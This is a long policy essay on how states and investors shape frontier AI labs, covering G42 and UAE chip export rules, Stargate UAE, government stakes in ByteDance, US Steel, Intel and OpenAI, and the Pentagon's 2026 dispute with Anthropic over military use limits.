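In an earlier bargain of this kind, an American company invested in an Emirati one rather than the reverse. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

G42 first had to agree to divest from China and switch to American technology, under an unusual deal with the American government (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It removed Huawei's equipment from its operations, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

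Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which developed it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, according to the press release in wallstreet-online's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42*. Both companies promised to comply with American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. According to The Next Web, Microsoft also obtained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

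As a minority shareholder in G42, Microsoft got a board seat, the right to inspect the company's work and a change of suppliers. People worry that a state investor might get similar powers over a lab. Microsoft got its powers because G42 needed American technology and Washington could cut off the supply. The $1.5 billion investment probably mattered less, since G42 already had funding from Abu Dhabi. A Gulf fund with 1 percent of OpenAI has no comparable leverage, unless its government also supplies something OpenAI can't easily find elsewhere, such as a very large data centre.

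In October 2025 the Financial Times reported on a 2022 American intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei and that China later used it to improve two of its missiles. G42 called this "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The alleged transfer predates the Microsoft deal, so it isn't evidence that the deal's conditions failed.

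G42 promised to divest its Chinese investments, but in July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an investment manager that press reports link to Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken on G42's China fund. G42 could thus keep its promise while the money stayed in the same circle of companies. A lab that bars G42 from some information would similarly have to consider MGX, Lunate and Mubadala.

### The 2025 agreement and what arrived

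In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a technology partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department had rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the UAE's chip imports. The preliminary agreement allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The White House said that in return the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

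The chips were to go into a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and American companies would help operate. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The UAE also promised to stop anyone from diverting the technology and to work with Washington to check who rents the machines.

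US approval for the chips came slowly. The first licences, in autumn 2025, covered a few companies and reportedly left out G42, which argued that its "gold-standard" security qualified it to own such chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In November the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had hoped for 100,000 a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years.

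Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of chips, of unstated size, had reached G42 before July 2026. Humain received some chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly run on them. Nobody has published a total for either company since. The State Department and members of Congress worried about G42's Chinese connections, and disagreements within the administration delayed approvals.

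In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's computers in the UAE in breach of export rules. The system may not yet have existed in April, when the State Department still described it as something G42 and its partners were exploring, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also said a separate secure computing environment at G42 was already operating.

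### The approved list

The Commerce Department changed its approach in July 2026. Under Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the text of the new rule, the UAE joined an export category that consists largely of NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that it is the only country there outside the international export-control regimes. An ordinary Emirati company still needs a licence for advanced AI chips, but the rule exempts three groups:

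- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

The bureau added that it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. MGX, which owns part of three frontier labs, therefore has a public assurance of favorable treatment from the office that licenses the labs' technology.

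G42 and Core42 can keep their exemption after April if they "become U.S. companies"; otherwise they must apply again. The rule does not define the phrase, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Bloomberg has reported that G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The Next Web reports that G42 declined to comment on any transaction, and that another option is to form a new company in the United States. Washington had previously asked G42 to change its suppliers, and is now asking for a change of ownership.

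Saudi Arabia got no such treatment, so Humain still needs licences. Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. At that ratio, the 84 megawatts that Humain announced with Nvidia in October 2026 would take about 29,000 chips, or most of its 2025 allowance. The American government would have to approve far more chips for Humain to deliver the 500 megawatts it promised xAI.

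### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 is building it through Khazna, its data-centre company, and the plan announced in 2025 was for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank also joined the project. If OpenAI moves in, its landlord will have the same chair as MGX, an OpenAI shareholder.

| Part of the campus | Planned capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
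|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | Built; tests of the equipment beginning |
| Stargate UAE, including those buildings | 1 GW | Preparations for the next phase under way |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | Under revision because of the war with Iran |

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the completion of the two buildings on December 8. They amount to 4 percent of the planned total. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that they were only entering the testing phase. No computing capacity at the campus is therefore known to be in use.

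It is also unclear whether OpenAI will use them. Officials had said it would be the first tenant and would eventually take all of Stargate UAE, which is 20 percent of the campus. But in September 2026 it had still not signed a lease, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by MSN. OpenAI may have signed since, because it was discussing more capacity in the Emirates during the autumn round.

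The war changed the plans for the site. The day after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran sent drones against American data centres in the Gulf. More than six months later, Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening Stargate UAE. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the 5-gigawatt project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to Stan (2026), the new design replaces the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites (*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

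Building in the Gulf may also have lost its financial advantage. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and about two years in the United States. Just Security finds that returns in the UAE would probably fall below American ones, assuming a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in non-computing construction costs and a war-insurance premium of 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. A lab that declined to build there could now give an Emirati shareholder a commercial reason, which would be easier than citing a lack of trust.

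The terms of control at Stargate UAE are only partly public. American companies would run the computers and G42 would control the buildings. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, compared four Emirati and Saudi AI projects and found that they vary significantly in how much operational control American companies keep and how much sovereignty the host country retains.

OpenAI has not said publicly whether it would keep its best models' weights in Abu Dhabi. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a data centre needs a copy of them to run the model. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the lab's safeguards, even after the lab has withdrawn it from customers. The lab can encrypt the weights and hold the keys in the United States, but encryption protects less well against people with prolonged physical access to the running machines. It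 could also keep its most dangerous models out of the Gulf and serve only smaller ones from Abu Dhabi, a safety decision its host would have reason to dislike.

### The crypto stake

The licences are also politically controversial. Senate Banking Democrats make the fullest case against them in *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report that relies mostly on press investigations. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial for about $500 million. Trump and his sons launched World Liberty, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024 with co-founders including Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. The deal reportedly sent at least $187 million to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. G42's chief executive and general counsel then joined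 World Liberty's board.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin's issuer can earn interest on the dollars behind it. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that this interest would be about $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family. They list ten later policy steps that helped the UAE, including the November chip licences, and argue that the sequence raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for the commerce secretary to testify.

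Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. World Liberty has denied any connection with chip policy. Helberg told Congress that the administration wants to export AI chips, so the accusation wrongly assumes the UAE got technology it could not otherwise have had. G42 attributes the July decision to years of engagement with several American administrations. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (CNBC, 2026) found no evidence in the rule itself that the crypto dealings had influenced it, and no investigation has found improper conduct.

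The payments are much better documented than any effect on policy. Some of the ten steps fit the allegation poorly. The administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule for every country, and in November it licensed as many chips for Humain as for G42, though nobody alleges a Saudi stake in World Liberty. G42 waited ten months after the purchase for its first licence. The July rule fits the allegation better, because it gave the UAE more than Saudi Arabia or Israel and singled out MGX. But the Commerce Department gave the UAE's support for the United States in the war as one of its reasons.

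The allegation matters to a lab even without proof. If Sheikh Tahnoon, MGX's chair, put improper pressure on a lab, it would most naturally complain to the American government. But its executives might hesitate to accuse a business partner of the president's family, and could not be sure of a fair hearing. The relationship could also reduce pressure on labs, since Tahnoon has less need of a lab to lobby for him if he has direct access to the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported that he went directly to the White House after the war began.

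### What a shareholder that needs licences might want

MGX owns stakes in rival labs, so it may not mind if one of them delays a release, but G42 would lose directly if Congress or the Commerce Department cut off its chips. Abu Dhabi may therefore care more about what a lab tells Washington than about when it releases a model.

A lab's policy advocacy affects who will be able to run powerful models and under what supervision, even though it isn't itself a safety decision. Suppose a lab's security team concludes that no frontier model should run in Abu Dhabi, and the lab is about to tell a Senate committee so while an Emirati fund is deciding whether to invest more in the lab. The executives could soften the testimony without anyone threatening them. It is hard to tell from labs' public positions whether this has happened. Anthropic's calls for controls on China don't hurt the Gulf, and OpenAI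 would have commercial reasons to favour exports to the UAE even if MGX held no shares in it.

The choice of a site creates a more direct conflict. G42 needs American partners to become American enough to keep its exemption, and a famous tenant would help to justify the campus. If OpenAI's engineers had judged the site too exposed to drones or theft during the autumn round, their advice could have upset both the lease and the funding. It is mildly reassuring that the Emiratis were leading OpenAI's funding round in October, although by September it had gone well over a year without signing a lease, but they may have expected it to sign.

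A lab could also come into conflict with the Emirati state over customers. The American and Emirati governments plan to control who can use the campus, and their checks would exclude some customers that a lab would refuse anyway, such as a front for the Chinese military. But an Emirati security agency would presumably pass. If a lab refused to let that agency use its model for surveillance, it would be refusing part of the state that controls the lab's power supply and perhaps owns some of its shares.

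Anthropic is the only one of the three labs missing from the bureau's list. It may simply never have asked, since Dario Amodei opposed putting large data centres in the Gulf. If Anthropic changed its mind, it would need approval from the department whose order led it to take two models offline in June.

### Licences as a source of security

The strongest defence of this system is that Washington can impose conditions that a lab could never obtain alone. G42 gave up Huawei's equipment, accepted Microsoft's audits and offered to let American officials monitor its computers, and it is now considering American owners. The Next Web argues that each concession earned only temporary permission, so G42 had to keep making them. Chips also age quickly, and the government, unlike a lab, could threaten to withhold the next generation of hardware from a host that stole the lab's weights.

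The July rule weakened this defence. Just Security argues that the administration gave up control over computing power for very little, since the UAE made no visible new security commitments. The old licences required limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres, but those licences no longer apply to the companies on the list. The exemption for Emirati government agencies has no end date.

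That probably overstates the loss. The rule keeps the bans on prohibited uses and users, and the bureau still has an export-control officer in the UAE. The bureau could also remove a company from the list as quickly as it added one, because such rules are exempt from public notice and comment. But an inspector who has to discover violations knows less than one who receives regular reports, and G42 has less reason to volunteer information once it no longer needs a licence for each order.

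Washington's priorities can also differ from a lab's. Officials used the licences to obtain investment pledges as well as security promises, and an administration that wants American AI to spread across the Gulf would be unhappy with a lab that kept its best model out of Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and xAI now depend on the bureau's list for easy access to chips in the UAE. Washington's control over that access might protect their weights from the host country, but Washington could also use it against them in a dispute.

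G42's deadline will test how the bureau uses this leverage. If G42 misses it, the bureau could extend the exemption in return for independent audits or limits on remote access, which would make a lab with computers in Abu Dhabi somewhat safer. Extending it in return for another investment pledge would bring American companies more Emirati money without protecting a lab's models.

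## Small government stakes with special rights: ByteDance, US Steel, Intel and OpenAI's offer

Washington can also become a shareholder. The foreign funds that own part of the labs seem to have ordinary shares and few rights, but a government sometimes takes a tiny stake with powers that no other shareholder has. China did this at ByteDance in 2021, and the United States did it at US Steel in June 2025. Two months later Washington bought almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and gave up nearly all say in how the company is run. In 2026 OpenAI discussed giving the American government 5 percent of its shares. The rights attached to a stake determine what a government can make the company do, while the stake's size mostly determines how much the government gains when the company grows.

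### One percent of a ByteDance subsidiary

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. In April 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund under China's internet regulator, bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary. The subsidiary holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. The firm paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000).

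The purchase gave the state one of the subsidiary's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, a government official. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the state's director has a say over strategy, mergers and senior executives' pay, and can choose who is in charge of censoring content. ByteDance has not published the terms, but other Chinese internet companies have similar arrangements. Weibo, a social network listed in New York, describes its own in filings to American regulators. A state fund with 1 percent of a Weibo subsidiary appoints one of three directors and can veto some decisions about content and future financing.

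TikTok has suggested that the state's share covers only the Chinese subsidiary, not the international app. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* treats this as less than a full denial.

The Chinese state could force changes at ByteDance before it bought 1 percent of the subsidiary, so its influence doesn't all come from the stake. In April 2018, three years before the purchase, regulators made ByteDance close a popular joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, because they considered it vulgar. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

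The director probably gives the state earlier access to decisions. A director can see a plan before launch and object in private, whereas a regulator usually acts after an app has caused offence. The equivalent at a lab would be an official who reads an unreleased model's test results and joins the discussion about whether to release it.

### The US Steel golden share

President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025. President Trump, who had also promised to stop the deal, ordered CFIUS to review it again and approved it in June. His main condition was a golden share. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) traces golden shares to Britain, which introduced them in the 1980s to protect newly privatised companies from hostile foreign takeovers. European governments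 used them less after the European Court of Justice ruled that several were unjustified restrictions on the movement of capital. Cooley and colleagues believe US Steel's is the first that CFIUS has required.

It consists of one share of Class G preferred stock, according to S&P Global, and Nippon Steel owns the rest of the company. Techdirt reproduces the section of US Steel's charter that lists its powers. Without the government's written consent, US Steel may not:

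- change its charter
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad
- reduce or delay the investments it has promised
- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant before June 18, 2027, or any other production site before June 18, 2035, except temporarily or in an emergency
- disregard the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade cases
- make a material acquisition of an American competitor
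- let its average prices over six months fall below 85 percent of a market index
- accept direct aid from the Japanese government, apart from research funding and loans on commercial terms
- cut employees' base salaries before June 18, 2030
- make major changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, unless they benefit the company

Any action on the list that US Steel takes without consent has no legal force. The charter names Trump personally and requires consent from him or someone he chooses while he is president. Under any other president, the power belongs to the two departments, according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The White House told the AP that the share goes to whoever is president, but the charter's wording contradicts this. The full security agreement between the companies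 and the government is not public.

The government used the golden share within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that work there would stop in November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company planned to keep paying them, possibly to comply with the ban on closing or idling the plant. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then told the company that Trump would exercise the golden share, according to Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*. US Steel reversed its decision on September 19 without explaining why (Fox 32 Chicago's *US Steel changes course and will keep processing raw steel*). In a statement quoted by The Japan Times (2025), it said it had originally aimed to keep "flexibility". Nobody asked a court whether the ban covered a plant that had stopped work but still paid its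 staff.

Two months later, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) authorised William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the veto. Trump also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. The company's summary of the deal had said this seat was for an "independent" director. Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel, but Trump can replace him.

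Most items on the list stop US Steel from doing less, for example by closing a plant or cutting investment. Safety decisions usually involve doing less too. If a lab's charter had a similar clause about models, the lab might need the president's consent to withdraw one, even after finding it dangerous. A clause could also require consent before a release, which would let the government slow the lab down. The effect of a golden share on safety would therefore depend on which decisions require consent.

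Cooley and colleagues warn that nothing prevents CFIUS from demanding a golden share in other foreign deals, without waiting for the president. If a lab gave a Gulf investor such as MGX an observer seat and so brought the stake under review, the American government could become a much more powerful shareholder than MGX. A purely passive stake would give CFIUS less opportunity to demand a golden share.

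### Intel: a tenth of the shares and almost no rights

On August 7, 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House and kept his job, and on August 22 Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid grants that Intel was already due under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the military.

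The government got much weaker terms at Intel than at US Steel, with no board seat and no information rights. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholders' approval, with limited exceptions, so its shares normally strengthen the people already in charge. It did get a warrant to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. Intel can still sell most of that business, but its other shareholders would then bear the cost of the warrant. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and at that price the cost would be something like $20 billion.

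There is little public evidence that the government has used its Intel stake to influence the company. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel in September 2025, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had played no part in the deal. Intel's rising share price isn't clear evidence of influence either, because chip stocks rose broadly over the same period.

The government's greatest influence over Intel came before it owned any shares, when it could withhold the grants and the president was demanding Tan's resignation. Intel warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could harm its business abroad, where it earned 76 percent of its revenue. OpenAI or Anthropic might face a similar problem with foreign customers if the American government owned part of it.

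### OpenAI's 5 percent

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Axios (2026) reported in June that Altman had already been promoting the idea to Trump administration officials for about a year. Trump took it up that month, telling reporters that Americans could become partners in the AI companies and that "they're gonna like it better". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible participants, and that Anthropic was staying out of the plan to donate shares. Anthropic has supported public funds that own stakes in AI, so it seems to object to this version rather than the general idea.

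On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's previous funding round. At November's $1.25 trillion valuation, it would be worth about $62 billion.

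OpenAI was offering shares to a government whose approval it needed. Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model a few days earlier, and the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. But Altman had been pushing the idea long before the delay, so the delay cannot have prompted it.

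The proposal leaves out nearly all the terms that would determine the government's influence, including who would vote the shares and whether the fund would have a director, an observer or any access to information. Axios mentions "Trump accounts", government-created investment accounts for children, as one way to distribute the shares. No official would control a block of votes if millions of households owned the shares individually, but the president might if political appointees managed them in a single fund. In either case, 5 percent would carry little weight in a shareholder vote because OpenAI's foundation appoints the directors.

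The talks were at a very early stage in July. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act, which the US government used to take its stake in Intel, does not cover AI labs. By early December 2026, OpenAI and the government had not announced an agreement, and Congress had not authorised one.

### Sanders's 50 percent

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger public stake of 50 percent. Altman asked to meet Sanders in June and offered to work with him on public ownership, but would not accept that figure. According to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), Sanders's team insisted on 50 percent because it would give the public decision-making power. Altman's version would share the wealth but leave the companies in control. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that people's books,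 songs and conversations made AI possible, so the public should own much of it and help decide its future.

The proposed *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax, payable in new shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and hand them over. Companies with other businesses would first have to split off their AI operations, so SpaceX would probably have to separate from xAI.

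A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would put representatives on each company's board and publish its votes every quarter. The representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders.

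One clause could be very useful to a lab that wants to withhold a model. It protects the government's representatives and the whole board from lawsuits over decisions that advance those goals. A director who voted to delay a model for public safety would not have to worry about investors suing over lost revenue.

The bill could also weaken some labs' existing safeguards. It would give the government half of every class of stock, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controls most of the board through one special share. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue a second such share to the government. The trust and the commission would then each have half of the votes for those directors, and the trust could not replace a director without the commission's agreement. The founders' special share would have the same problem, as would the OpenAI foundation's powers if they belong to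 a class of stock. The drafters may not have intended this, and could fix it with an exemption.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

| Case | Stake | Board seat | Vetoes | Information | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2021 | 1% of a subsidiary | One of three | Reported say over content and senior staff | Through the director | No known limits |
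| US Steel, 2025 | One preferred share | One | The ten listed above | Through the director, plus government monitoring | Written consent instead of votes |
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | None | None, but a warrant discourages a sale of the factories | No special rights | With Intel's board, with few exceptions |
| OpenAI, offer of 2026 | 5% | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Sanders bill, 2026 | 50% | As many as its votes can win | Could block any shareholder vote | Through its directors | For the bill's five goals; votes published |

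### Would a public shareholder help a lab refuse?

The best argument for public ownership concerns wealth more than safety. Noema supports the fund in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* because it expects wealth to go increasingly to whoever owns the machines. The payments depend heavily on the size of the stake. If a fund owned 5 percent of OpenAI at November's valuation and paid out 5 percent of its value each year, every American would get about $9 a year. Adding 5 percent of Anthropic and SpaceX would raise this to about $35. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts the first payment under the bill at more than $1,000 per person.

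The same numbers bear on the main objection, that a government which owns shares in a lab has a reason not to restrict it. Axios raised this about OpenAI's offer, because the White House would have a financial interest in the releases it reviews. A payment of $9 seems unlikely to change anyone's mind about a dangerous model, but a payment of $1,000 might, because voters would notice if it shrank after their government delayed a release. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 the next year, according to figures in the Sanders bill, a drop residents would easily have noticed. But governments do sometimes regulate industries that bring them money, such as tobacco, where they tax cigarettes heavily and also restrict their sale.

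Like MGX, a fund with shares in every lab would lose little if one lab held back a model, but much more if all the labs paused together. Anthropic has proposed ways to coordinate such a pause if AI systems become too powerful, and the government is probably the only body that could enforce one across the industry. A fund designed to be neutral between competitors would therefore give the government its strongest conflict of interest over an industry-wide pause, the measure for which its help matters most.

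American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes government ownership in general, worries that directors from outside the government might change their positions for fear of retaliation, and that companies might use their connection with the government to keep out new competitors. It also doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating competitors, since the government's representatives at every company would have the same goals. These concerns are reasonable, but they are based on incentives, not on any AI company's experience.

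A democratic government might also use its shares to argue for caution. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a director who answers to elected officials could raise dangers that investors would prefer to ignore. Even the 5 percent stake OpenAI offered would exceed the 2 percent that Delaware law requires to sue over the company's public purpose. If the law that created a public fund allowed such suits, the fund might be more willing than Microsoft or SoftBank to demand more caution. A fund that had promised to vote with the board, as the government did at Intel, would be much less likely to sue.

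The American government can already slow a lab down without owning any shares, as the delay to GPT-5.6 showed. It mostly lacks an established way to make a lab release or supply something the lab wants to withhold, the central issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use. A golden share modelled on US Steel's would provide one, and it would belong to the president personally. The Sanders bill spreads the power among seven commissioners, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing the protections that stop presidents from dismissing such officials. If a president could dismiss them freely, a lab's ability to refuse would depend on four commissioners being willing to risk their jobs.

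## The Pentagon and Anthropic: government pressure without shares

In February 2026, the American government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, although it owned no part of the company. The dispute ended in court, where both sides had to produce emails and sworn statements, so it left more evidence than most attempts by a state to change a lab's safety decision. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

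### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contracts. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of stopping that use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits were already in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

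That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake would be grave. He argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a use might be lawful only because Congress had never considered it.

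In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on February 24, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

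Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power and own more than a quarter of it.

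Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

### What the other labs did

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said its contract accepted all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Because OpenAI presented these limits as compatible with the Pentagon's clause, they probably restrict the military little more than the law already does. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". According to press reports, xAI had accepted the clause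 for classified work a few days before OpenAI's announcement.

Employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon could manage without Claude because other suppliers were available. Michael said in June that the department was roughly two-thirds of the way through moving off Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic's refusal therefore limited the military's use of Claude but probably had much less effect on its use of AI overall.

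### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the first law. On April 8, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second. Its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war.

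Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the first law, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

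About a week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This was because Lin's ruling had not affected the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's answer that the law covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, "manipulate" can mean to control and "deny" can mean to decline to allow, so an openly stated contractual limit can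 count as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage. She objected that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Henderson's argument seems stronger, since a supplier that announces its terms in advance is very different from a saboteur. Frazier (2026) also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had other kinds of threat in mind. But the majority's reading is the law for now, and any lab that writes use limits into a military contract risks the same exclusion.

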